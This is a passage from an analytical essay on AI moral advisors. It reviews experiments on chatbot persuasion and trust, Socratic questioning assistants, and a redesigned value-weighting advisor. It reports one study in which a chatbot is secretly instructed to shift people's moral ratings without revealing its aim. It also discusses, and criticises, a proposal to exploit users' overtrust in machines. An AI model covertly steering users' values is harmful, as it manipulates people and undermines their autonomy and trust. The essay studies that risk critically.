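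The second study did include new questions, which asked how far participants agreed with 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and gun restrictions, and how likely they were to vote for them. The analysis linked the duty-based model to higher duty scores, and those scores to less agreement with 10 of the policies and weaker intentions to vote for all 11. The utilitarian model had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected duty-minded people to be wary of endorsing any change that might violate a moral value. But the researchers did not assign duty scores at random, so something else could have influenced both people's scores and their policy views.

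These results matter for advisors that come with a ready-made moral outlook. A user who chose a utilitarian version and discussed her decisions with it for a year might become more utilitarian. If she then revised the weights she gave her values, they would fit the advice better, partly because the advice had shaped them. Giubilini and Savulescu would want to call this progress towards reflective equilibrium, but a user of a Catholic version might feel just as sure that she had made progress.

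### Five-minute chats with a hidden aim

A chatbot can also influence people without openly arguing for anything. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot for five minutes each. The researchers had secretly instructed it to make participants more lenient if they had rated the act above 5, and stricter if they had rated it below 5. After rating each of the other four acts, participants chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

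| Type of chat | Average rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot encouraged leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot encouraged strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The figures for strictness cover only 26 people, because many participants rated no act below 5. The other rows cover the 47 who returned after two weeks. The immediate effects were large, with a d of 0.83 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness. The further changes over the two weeks were small enough to be due to chance, although Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger.

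The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them, because some were extreme only by chance. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separated the acts in the neutral condition that people had first rated high from those they had first rated low. Ratings of neither set changed much straight after the chat, so the immediate effect of the persuasive chats seems real. However, the high ratings also fell over the next two weeks, so some of the lasting change after the persuasive chats may have happened without them.

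Thinking about the manager for five minutes might also make people's judgments less extreme, whichever way the chatbot argued, and the neutral chats did not include that time. If the researchers had randomized the direction of persuasion for each act, they could have separated the chatbot's influence from both of these effects.

The chatbot was instructed to steer people mainly through questions and comparisons and never to reveal its aim. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as the neutral chatbot, and Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants were unaware of its influence. The ratings are only indirect evidence, since people can like a chatbot they know is trying to persuade them. But if the inference is right, a chatbot can direct what people think about while they feel they are thinking for themselves.

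The chats had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. Teng and colleagues suggest that this is because the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality. People can also change their moral rating of an act without changing what they want to do about it.

### Arguing against a first answer

A value-ranking advisor will sometimes contradict what its user thinks. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) studied how people respond to such disagreement. They asked 56 Japanese adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83 about the footbridge dilemma and the switch dilemma, in which someone can divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. An experimenter reminded each participant of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT producing an argument against it. The participant then read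 the argument aloud and answered again.

About 32 per cent of people reversed their judgement in the switch dilemma and 37 per cent in the footbridge dilemma. Older people did so more often (39 and 41 per cent) than younger people (23 and 32 per cent), although this difference could be due to chance. In the switch dilemma, older people's ratings also moved significantly further than younger people's. In the footbridge dilemma, older people who reversed their judgement had lower scores on most of the cognitive tests than those who did not.

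Some of these people would probably have changed their answers without hearing an argument, as up to a fifth did on similar dilemmas in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's earlier work. Reading a counterargument aloud in front of an experimenter may also have added some pressure. Tamura and colleagues had no group that heard the counterargument from a person, so their study cannot show that AI was more persuasive than a human would have been.

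In a dissertation reporting four studies, Wolff found no meaningful difference between the influence of AI and human advisors. In one study, participants made a decision, received advice and decided again. Advice that contradicted their first decision often unsettled it, whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

In Tamura and colleagues' study, neither general trust in AI nor experience with chatbots predicted who changed their mind. People were more likely to reverse their answer if they had found the dilemma difficult or, in the switch case, if they had felt unsure. This is a concern for value-ranking advisors, because people will mostly consult them about decisions they find difficult. Changing one's answer is not necessarily bad, since a person who is unsure has good reason to listen to advice. Tamura and colleagues say their design cannot distinguish sensible updating from conformity,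 undue persuasion or letting the AI do the thinking.

### Whom people trust

People follow moral advice from AI more readily than their opinion of it would suggest. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI. Even when they agreed with the advice, they were less confident that they would agree with the advisor next time if it was an AI.

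Participants also trusted both human and AI advisors less when the advice was to kill one person as a means of saving others, even after the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with it. In one study, participants guessed which of four unnamed advisors was most likely to be an AI, and almost half chose the one that always gave the utilitarian answer. People may therefore distrust AI advisors partly because they expect them to recommend sacrificing individuals for the greater good.

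*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) surveyed 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisors more than AI, but still adjusted their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on duty.

According to Landes and colleagues, people in a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025) rated a language model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than a human expert's. This need not conflict with the distrust that Myers and Everett found, because people can think advice is good and still doubt the adviser. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, the supposed source of the advice affected how reliable people thought the adviser was, but not how good they thought the advice was. High ratings also do not show that the advice was right, since a confident, well-written answer could impress people even if it misjudged what loyalty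 requires.

Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports a study suggesting that how an AI communicates has to suit the seriousness of the situation, and that a friendly or logical manner does not earn trust by itself.

People trusted advisors much more when they agreed with the advisor, which may be the most relevant finding for a value-ranking advisor. In Myers and Everett's first study, agreement predicted trust better than whether the advisor was a human or an AI. An advisor that works from a user's own values should often agree with her, so she will probably come to trust it. But Giubilini and Savulescu expect users to learn most from advice that seems wrong to them, which is the advice they are least likely to trust. A long run of agreeable advice might make a user more willing to consider a surprising recommendation, or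 it might equally make her stop checking the advice.

### A trial that could separate deference from reflection

A better trial would follow people for months and test them after they had stopped using the advisor. It could recruit people who regularly face moral decisions, such as new managers or people caring for elderly parents. Before any of them used AI, researchers would measure on several days how much weight they gave each value, and have them judge a set of cases.

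The researchers would then randomly assign them to three groups. One would use a value-ranking advisor that recommends an option and shows the scores behind it. Another would use an assistant that asks questions but never recommends anything. The third would think about the same cases for just as long without AI help, so that extra thinking time could not explain any difference. After three months, and again several months later, everyone would judge new cases without a tool.

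Moral cases have no agreed correct answers, so the researchers would need several measures. They could check whether participants' judgements fit their values, measuring those values again at the end in case they had changed. They could also check whether participants notice relevant facts and ignore irrelevant details, such as the order of the options. To test understanding, they could ask participants to explain each judgement and say what would change it. A user who has only learned "talk to him first" may not know whether that still holds if a junior colleague is about to take the blame. Raters who do not know which group each participant was in could assess the explanations.

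In a further test, researchers would make the advisor give a badly wrong score in a few invented cases and record who noticed. They would then tell everyone that the advice had been faulty and ask them to judge those cases again. Anyone who had relied on the advisor's word would no longer have a reason to follow it and should reconsider, but anyone who had seen a good reason for themselves could keep their answer. The researchers should not do this with real decisions, because someone could lose a friend or a job by following the wrong advice.

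Measuring conduct is harder, since people may exaggerate how well they behave. Researchers could ask participants what they intend to do about a real decision, then check later with someone who knows them, if both people consent. They could also let participants privately divide part of their payment between themselves and a charity. A private choice that costs participants money is better evidence of their motives than a rating, though a user who gives family a weight of 1 might have good reasons to keep the money.

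The table shows what each outcome would look like in the group that used the value-ranking advisor.

| Main effect of the advisor | New cases without the tool | Explanations | After learning that advice was faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | About as good as the group without AI | Repeat the advice but cannot adapt it | Most people abandon their answer |
| Reflection | Better than the group without AI | Give reasons and apply them to changed cases | People keep answers they can still justify |
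| Deskilling | Worse than the group without AI | Miss facts they would once have noticed | People struggle to decide without the advice |

Results would probably be mixed. People might defer to the value-ranking advisor on technical questions and reflect on personal ones, or read its explanations carefully for the first month and then stop. Researchers could test how much the explanations matter by hiding them from half of its users.

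The trial would also need to be much larger than most of these experiments. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 16 / d² people. A difference of 0.7, similar to the shifts in Lyu and colleagues' second study, requires only about 33 people per group. But they measured those shifts on dilemmas that people had just discussed, and the effect on new cases months later would probably be much smaller. If it were 0.2, each group would need about 400 people, or 1,200 across three groups. Lyu and colleagues lost about a fifth of their participants in three weeks, so a trial lasting several months should probably start with at least 1,500.

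## Designs that ask users to reason before advising them

A value-ranking advisor weighs the user's values and recommends an action, which the user can accept or reject. With Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant, the user always proposes a solution to the moral conflict first. The software then tests that solution by asking questions and pointing out flaws in the argument, and the user makes the decision.

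### What the Socratic assistant does

Lara and Deckers compare the assistant to a midwife, Plato's image for Socrates, because it helps people produce a judgement of their own. They drop Plato's idea that the truth is already hidden inside the person, and ask only that the judgement stand up to questioning. The assistant has six functions:

1. Check the facts. Facts cannot prove a moral judgement, but they can refute one that rests on a false premise.
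2. Clarify concepts. Words such as "guilt" and "person" have several meanings, and choosing between them often involves a moral view, so ethicists would help to configure this part.
3. Test the logic. The software looks for fallacies and for judgements that do not fit together. Someone who defends one act because it makes everyone happier, and another because it respects a person whatever the effect on happiness, would have to find a further principle that reconciles the two.
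4. Test ethical plausibility. The software sets out the main theoretical positions on the issue, along with the law and common opinion, because flawless logic can lead to a foolish conclusion.
5. Warn of personal limitations, such as hunger, exhaustion, heat or noise.
6. Help carry out the decision, much as medical software combines a patient's symptoms and history to suggest a treatment.

Suppose the user whose friend pads his expense claims first says she will stay silent, because friends look after each other and everyone at the company does it. The assistant asks how she knows everyone does it, and she admits she knows of two people. It asks whether looking after a friend includes helping him avoid trouble he will probably get into anyway, and she isn't sure. It reminds her that she once called a stranger's false claims theft, and asks how her friend's are different. She says he has money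 problems, but agrees she would not excuse a stranger who had them too. It tells her that padded claims can count as fraud, though many people would hesitate to report a friend. Since she has mentioned sleeping badly, it asks whether she needs to decide tonight. The next day she says she will talk to him, and it helps her plan how to begin.

She chose the option the weighted sum recommended, but she can also explain what was wrong with her first idea. That should help her if another friend does something similar.

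Lara and Deckers found precedents in teaching software. One program dealt with Dax Cowart, a badly burned patient who wanted his painful treatment to stop. It asked users at intervals whether his doctors should let him die, then showed them information and points of view that might change their minds.

Lara's expanded version of the assistant is called SocrAI. Lara argues that it would be easier to design than software built on moral principles, because such principles often conflict, while the demands for clear concepts, accurate facts and valid logic seldom do. SocrAI could also learn how best to question people. For example, it might learn that a user does better if it lets her follow a mistaken argument to its end before she sees the problem.

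Jon Rueda, who studies the ethics of new technologies, said in Nautilus' *Can AI help us be better people?* that nobody had developed the assistant commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara. Today users can get something similar by telling a general chatbot to ask them questions without giving its opinion.

### Software that argues for an answer

Klincewicz wants software to answer a question such as "should I report this?" with a yes or no and then argue for its answer. The argument would start from uncontroversial premises and draw on Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice. The software might choose the theory closest to the user's own outlook, or use several at once.

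Klincewicz's example is again John, who can dismiss a reminder of his own values because he does not think they cover the Chinese victim. An argument that everyone deserves respect is harder to dismiss, because John has to act on it, openly reject it, or knowingly hold two conflicting beliefs. Klincewicz admits that John would probably keep his prejudice, but thinks that seeing the conflict would give him a real chance to change his mind.

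John might also simply trust the machine. According to Klincewicz, trust between people depends on feelings, which leaves it open to bias, while trust in machines depends more on how well they have performed. People sometimes trust automated systems more than they should, and Klincewicz proposes to use this tendency. John might accept an argument from software that he would reject from a person.

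This part of the proposal is weak. People can trust an autopilot because it has a record of landing planes safely, but no comparable record could show that software is right about justice. In experiments, people have trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones, even when they followed the advice. If John reports the officer only because he overrates the machine, he is deferring to it, and the argument has not influenced his decision.

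Arguing can change people's answers, but the duty-based and utilitarian chatbots in Lyu and colleagues' first study were about equally persuasive. A system's persuasiveness is therefore not evidence that it changes people's minds for the better.

### Persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

Software that tries to change people's values for their own good can be criticized as paternalistic. Klincewicz borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin: making drivers wear seat belts is a trivial interference, but banning mountain climbing could take away something central to a climber's idea of who he is. Religious beliefs can be just as central, and unfortunately so can racist ones. So when software tries to argue John out of his racism, it interferes with his idea of himself, and some philosophers think he should be free to keep that idea.

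Klincewicz replies that persuasion, unlike coercion, does not violate autonomy, because it leaves the decision to the person. A manipulator can still give reasons that play on someone's neuroses, bury her in information so that she can't think, or stress the evidence for one side while hiding evidence for the other. Even honest persuasion can infringe on autonomy if it expresses a negative attitude to the listener or leaves no opportunity to deliberate. Klincewicz thinks the software avoids both faults, because it has no more attitudes than a thermostat does and it invites John to think about something he would otherwise have ignored. John would also have decided to use the software.

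The comparison with a thermostat leaves out the people who build the software, who do have attitudes and may design it around a low opinion of its users. The plan to exploit undue trust is also hard to reconcile with the rule against manipulation, since it relies on a weakness in John's reasoning. Choosing whichever theory is most likely to move him has a similar problem if the software hides that theory's faults. The system would come much closer to Klincewicz's own standard if it named the theory, explained the choice and gave the best objection to the theory.

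In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) objects that Klincewicz assumes immoral behaviour is easy to recognise. Recognising it is easy in John's case, but people usually turn to ethics because the answer is unclear. Richter also worries about hidden assumptions, which users cannot allow for if they do not know about them, and cites evidence that recent versions of ChatGPT mostly give utilitarian answers to dilemmas.

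### A panel of mentors

In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels (2023) argue that auxiliary enhancement faces a dilemma. Software that only helps people apply their existing values accommodates their differences but does little to improve them morally, and people who start with bad values may become "more consistently wrong". Software that promotes a particular moral view comes close to exhaustive enhancement for people who disagree with that view, because they can only follow its advice or carry on as before.

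The second half of the dilemma seems too strong, because people who at first disagree with an argument can later be convinced by it, and then they are not just obeying. Volkman and Gabriels themselves warn against overstating the first half. Most people are not completely misguided, so greater consistency and better information can do them some good.

They think Lara and Deckers are moving in the right direction but object to the assistant's neutrality, because the real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They also doubt that near-term AI could judge with more nuance than a clever adolescent, which falls short of practical wisdom. Models have improved greatly since 2023, which weakens this doubt but not the objection to neutrality.

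Volkman and Gabriels also doubt that calm and conformity always improve judgement. Rosa Parks broke the law in 1955 when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, and anger at injustice helped drive the civil rights movement. A Socratic assistant might have told her that her view conflicted with the law and that she was in no state to make an important decision.

In one proposed alternative, AI mentors, each from a different wisdom tradition, would argue with each other and with the user. The record of these debates would resemble a growing book that the user co-writes and edits. Developers could add mentors one at a time. They would judge success by how clearly, cogently, deeply and sensitively users take part in the discussion, much as teachers judge philosophy students.

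Volkman and Gabriels accept that this could make moral improvement harder and that a debate may end without an answer. They think a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder. That is a reasonable aim for an ethics course, but less helpful to someone who has to face her friend at work tomorrow.

### Objections to questioning

Questions can steer people, just as answers can. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment was designed to do this, and even neutral thinking partners have shifted people's stated values. Warning users about a bias may not protect them. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants changed people's attitudes on social issues even after a warning.

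The exchange about the expense claims was not neutral either. The assistant asked about trouble that the friend "will probably get into anyway", which assumes someone will catch him and makes silence look pointless. A different assistant might have asked how she would feel if he lost his job. Designers could require a comparable question about every option, though they would have to decide which questions are comparable.

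One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is whether the user knows that what she values "is not a common value". They do not want the system to favour common opinion, but the question puts pressure on anyone who holds an unusual view, such as an opponent of slavery in a slaveholding society.

Questioning also takes time and effort. People don't want long questioning over a minor choice such as which bin to use, and the surgeon woken at 3 a.m. has only minutes to choose a patient. She could practise on past cases during the day, but that would be training rather than help with the decision in front of her. Lara admits that users may find the process unpleasant, as the people Socrates questions in Plato's early dialogues often do, though users may mind less if the software has no doctrine to teach. Lara also concedes that only people who to some extent value an examined life will be willing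 to take part. Those who never examine their values are therefore the least likely to use the software, though they probably have the most to gain from it.

Finally, a user may reason well towards a bad end. Volkman and Gabriels describe experiments in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who have consensual sex once, using contraception. Most people condemned it before looking for reasons, and many kept their view after repeatedly failing to find any. Whether or not their view is right, people who reason this way could use a Socratic assistant to build a better defence of what they already think. If the user wants to protect her friend by letting a junior colleague take the blame, practice in reasoning may only improve her excuses.

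### Trials of question-asking systems

Some recent trials suggest that questions from AI can change how people think, although most measured something other than skill at moral reasoning.

In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tested whether a structured conversation could make people more willing to admit that they might be wrong. They randomly assigned 400 people to a Socratic dialogue about intellectual humility or to an unrelated conversation of the same length. In the dialogue, a language model explained the idea, then asked participants to apply it to examples, evaluate situations, and invent situations of their own. Its questions built on their answers.

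On a seven-point scale, humility rose by 0.26 points after the dialogue and by 0.07 after the unrelated conversation, a moderate difference (g = 0.46, where g is similar to d). About 14.5 per cent of the dialogue group improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5 per cent of the control group. The difference between the groups, in points, was the same two weeks later.

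That is encouraging, because someone who admits she might be wrong is more likely to reconsider her values. But the participants rated their own humility after a conversation that taught them why humility is good, so some may have given the answers they thought they should. The dialogue also combined teaching with questions, and the comparison cannot separate their effects. The trial did not test whether participants made better moral judgements.

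*Beyond argumentation* reports two experiments on American policy disputes with 5,000 participants in all. An AI system prompted people to set out the arguments for their position. In the first experiment, this moderated extreme views on mental-health-based gun regulation more than reflective writing, AI help with managing emotions or AI grammar correction did. The comparison with reflective writing makes it less likely that time spent thinking explains the whole effect.

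The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identification. People with extreme positions again became more moderate in their ratings. They also gave more to causes across the party divide and endorsed fewer extreme comments. They felt as much in control of their views as people in the comparison group.

However, their arguments did not get better. They seem to have moderated because they considered other points of view more. The effect was concentrated among people who had started out unsure, were easily swayed by political leaders, or had little contact with the other party. After a month the results were mixed, with hardly any effect on issues that people had not discussed. Considering other views is part of good moral thinking, but a lasting skill should carry over to new issues. Moderation is also not always an improvement, since on some questions the extreme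 view is correct.

A small classroom study comes closer to moral reasoning. *Blackboard's AI Conversations and the Potential of Socratic AI Chatbots* (2026) describes 79 trainee primary teachers who discussed social justice with a questioning chatbot. Their answers became less superficial and more reflective as the questions continued. However, the trainees' own teachers guided the chatbot's prompts. Better answers during a conversation also do not show that the trainees would reason better without the chatbot.

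*The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2026) compared the advice that five models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave in four roles: a Socratic questioner, a comforting "guardian angel", a rational counsellor and a "virtue exemplar" that combined the other three. Researchers played the user in six scripted dilemmas, including one about a friend who confesses to a serious offence and begs for secrecy. Two raters scored the replies from 1 to 7 on six qualities, such as support for autonomy, recognition of emotion and constructive challenge.

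| Role | Average score | Spread across the six qualities | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic questioner | 5.95 | 1.35 | 4.60 |
| Guardian angel | 5.92 | 1.05 | 4.86 |
| Rational counsellor | 4.02 | 0.90 | 3.13 |
| Virtue exemplar | 5.64 | 0.28 | 5.36 |

The Socratic role had the highest average, but the virtue exemplar won overall because the final score subtracts the spread from the average. The result therefore depends on how much it matters for an adviser to be good at everything. A grieving user may need sympathy more than questions, but she could also use a different adviser on a different day. The scores do not show whether anyone would learn from these conversations, because no real users took part.

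### A value-ranking advisor that asks first

Designers could combine the Socratic order with the weighted sum. In the expense case, the advisor would first ask the user what she is inclined to do, why, and how sure she is. Suppose she again says she will stay silent. The advisor would then have her set the deciding scores herself before showing her all the weights, scores and totals.

With the original figures, talking gets 0.63, reporting 0.19 and silence -0.65. The advisor would recommend talking and add what would reverse that advice. For any two options a and b, it can work out the weight at which they tie:

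wᵢ* = wᵢ - (S(a) - S(b)) / (sᵢ(a) - sᵢ(b))

Here S is an option's total score, wᵢ is the user's weight for a value, and sᵢ is the option's score on that value. Talking scores 0.44 higher than reporting overall and 1.1 higher on relationships, so reporting scores higher overall if the weight on relationships falls below 0.7 - 0.44 / 1.1 = 0.3. The table gives the points at which the two options tie if only one number changes.

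| Value | Weight now | Weight for a tie | Reporting's score now | Score for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.9 | None | 0.8 | None |
| Not harming | 0.8 | 0.07 | -0.5 | 0.05 |
| Relationships | 0.7 | 0.30 | -0.9 | -0.27 |
| Legality | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.0 | None |

The user can see that arguing about fairness is pointless, because even giving it the maximum weight would not change the advice. The choice between talking and reporting depends mostly on the friendship. She can also see that no change to a single weight would make silence, her first idea, rank above talking.

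Few people know what a weight of 0.3 means, so the advisor should explain it in words. It could say that it would recommend reporting if she cared less than a third as much about relationships as about fairness. It should also test two changes at once. Lowering the weight on relationships to 0.5 would not reverse the advice, and neither would raising reporting's score on relationships to -0.4, but making both changes would reverse it, with reporting at 0.62 and talking at 0.59.

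This design answers much of the complaint that users are passive, because the user must first make her own judgement, can see how her values lead to the advice, and sets the score that decides the case. It also weakens Landes and colleagues' objection to authority machines, because the advice comes with reasons. The advisor cannot make her read them, but before she accepts the advice, it could ask her to explain in her own words what would change it.

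Asking for her view first would not stop her from deferring to the advisor too easily. About a third of the people in Tamura and colleagues' study reversed a judgement they had already given. Afterwards, the researchers told them that the AI had not determined that their judgement was incorrect. Before showing its totals, an advisor should similarly explain that silence scored badly because it fits her weights badly, which does not prove that silence is wrong.

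The amount of questioning could depend on the decision. If a user asks which bin an empty cup goes in, the advisor should just answer. In an emergency, it could give its advice and the main thing that would reverse it, and leave the questions until later. Users could ask for the full process whenever they wanted to practice reasoning.

The designers still influence the user by choosing which scores to ask about and how to word the questions. A user with cruel values could give thoughtful answers throughout, so the advisor would still need moral filters. A user who sees the tipping points also knows exactly which number to change if she dislikes the advice. The advisor could ask for a reason before accepting the change, then show how the new weight would have altered its earlier recommendations. If she lowers relationships to 0.25 to justify reporting her friend, she may find that it would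 also have told her to miss her sister's birthday.

The redesign would also do little to motivate her. She may understand the advice, agree with it and still put off the conversation with her friend. The advisor could ask her to choose a day and remind her when it comes, but she would still have to want to go.
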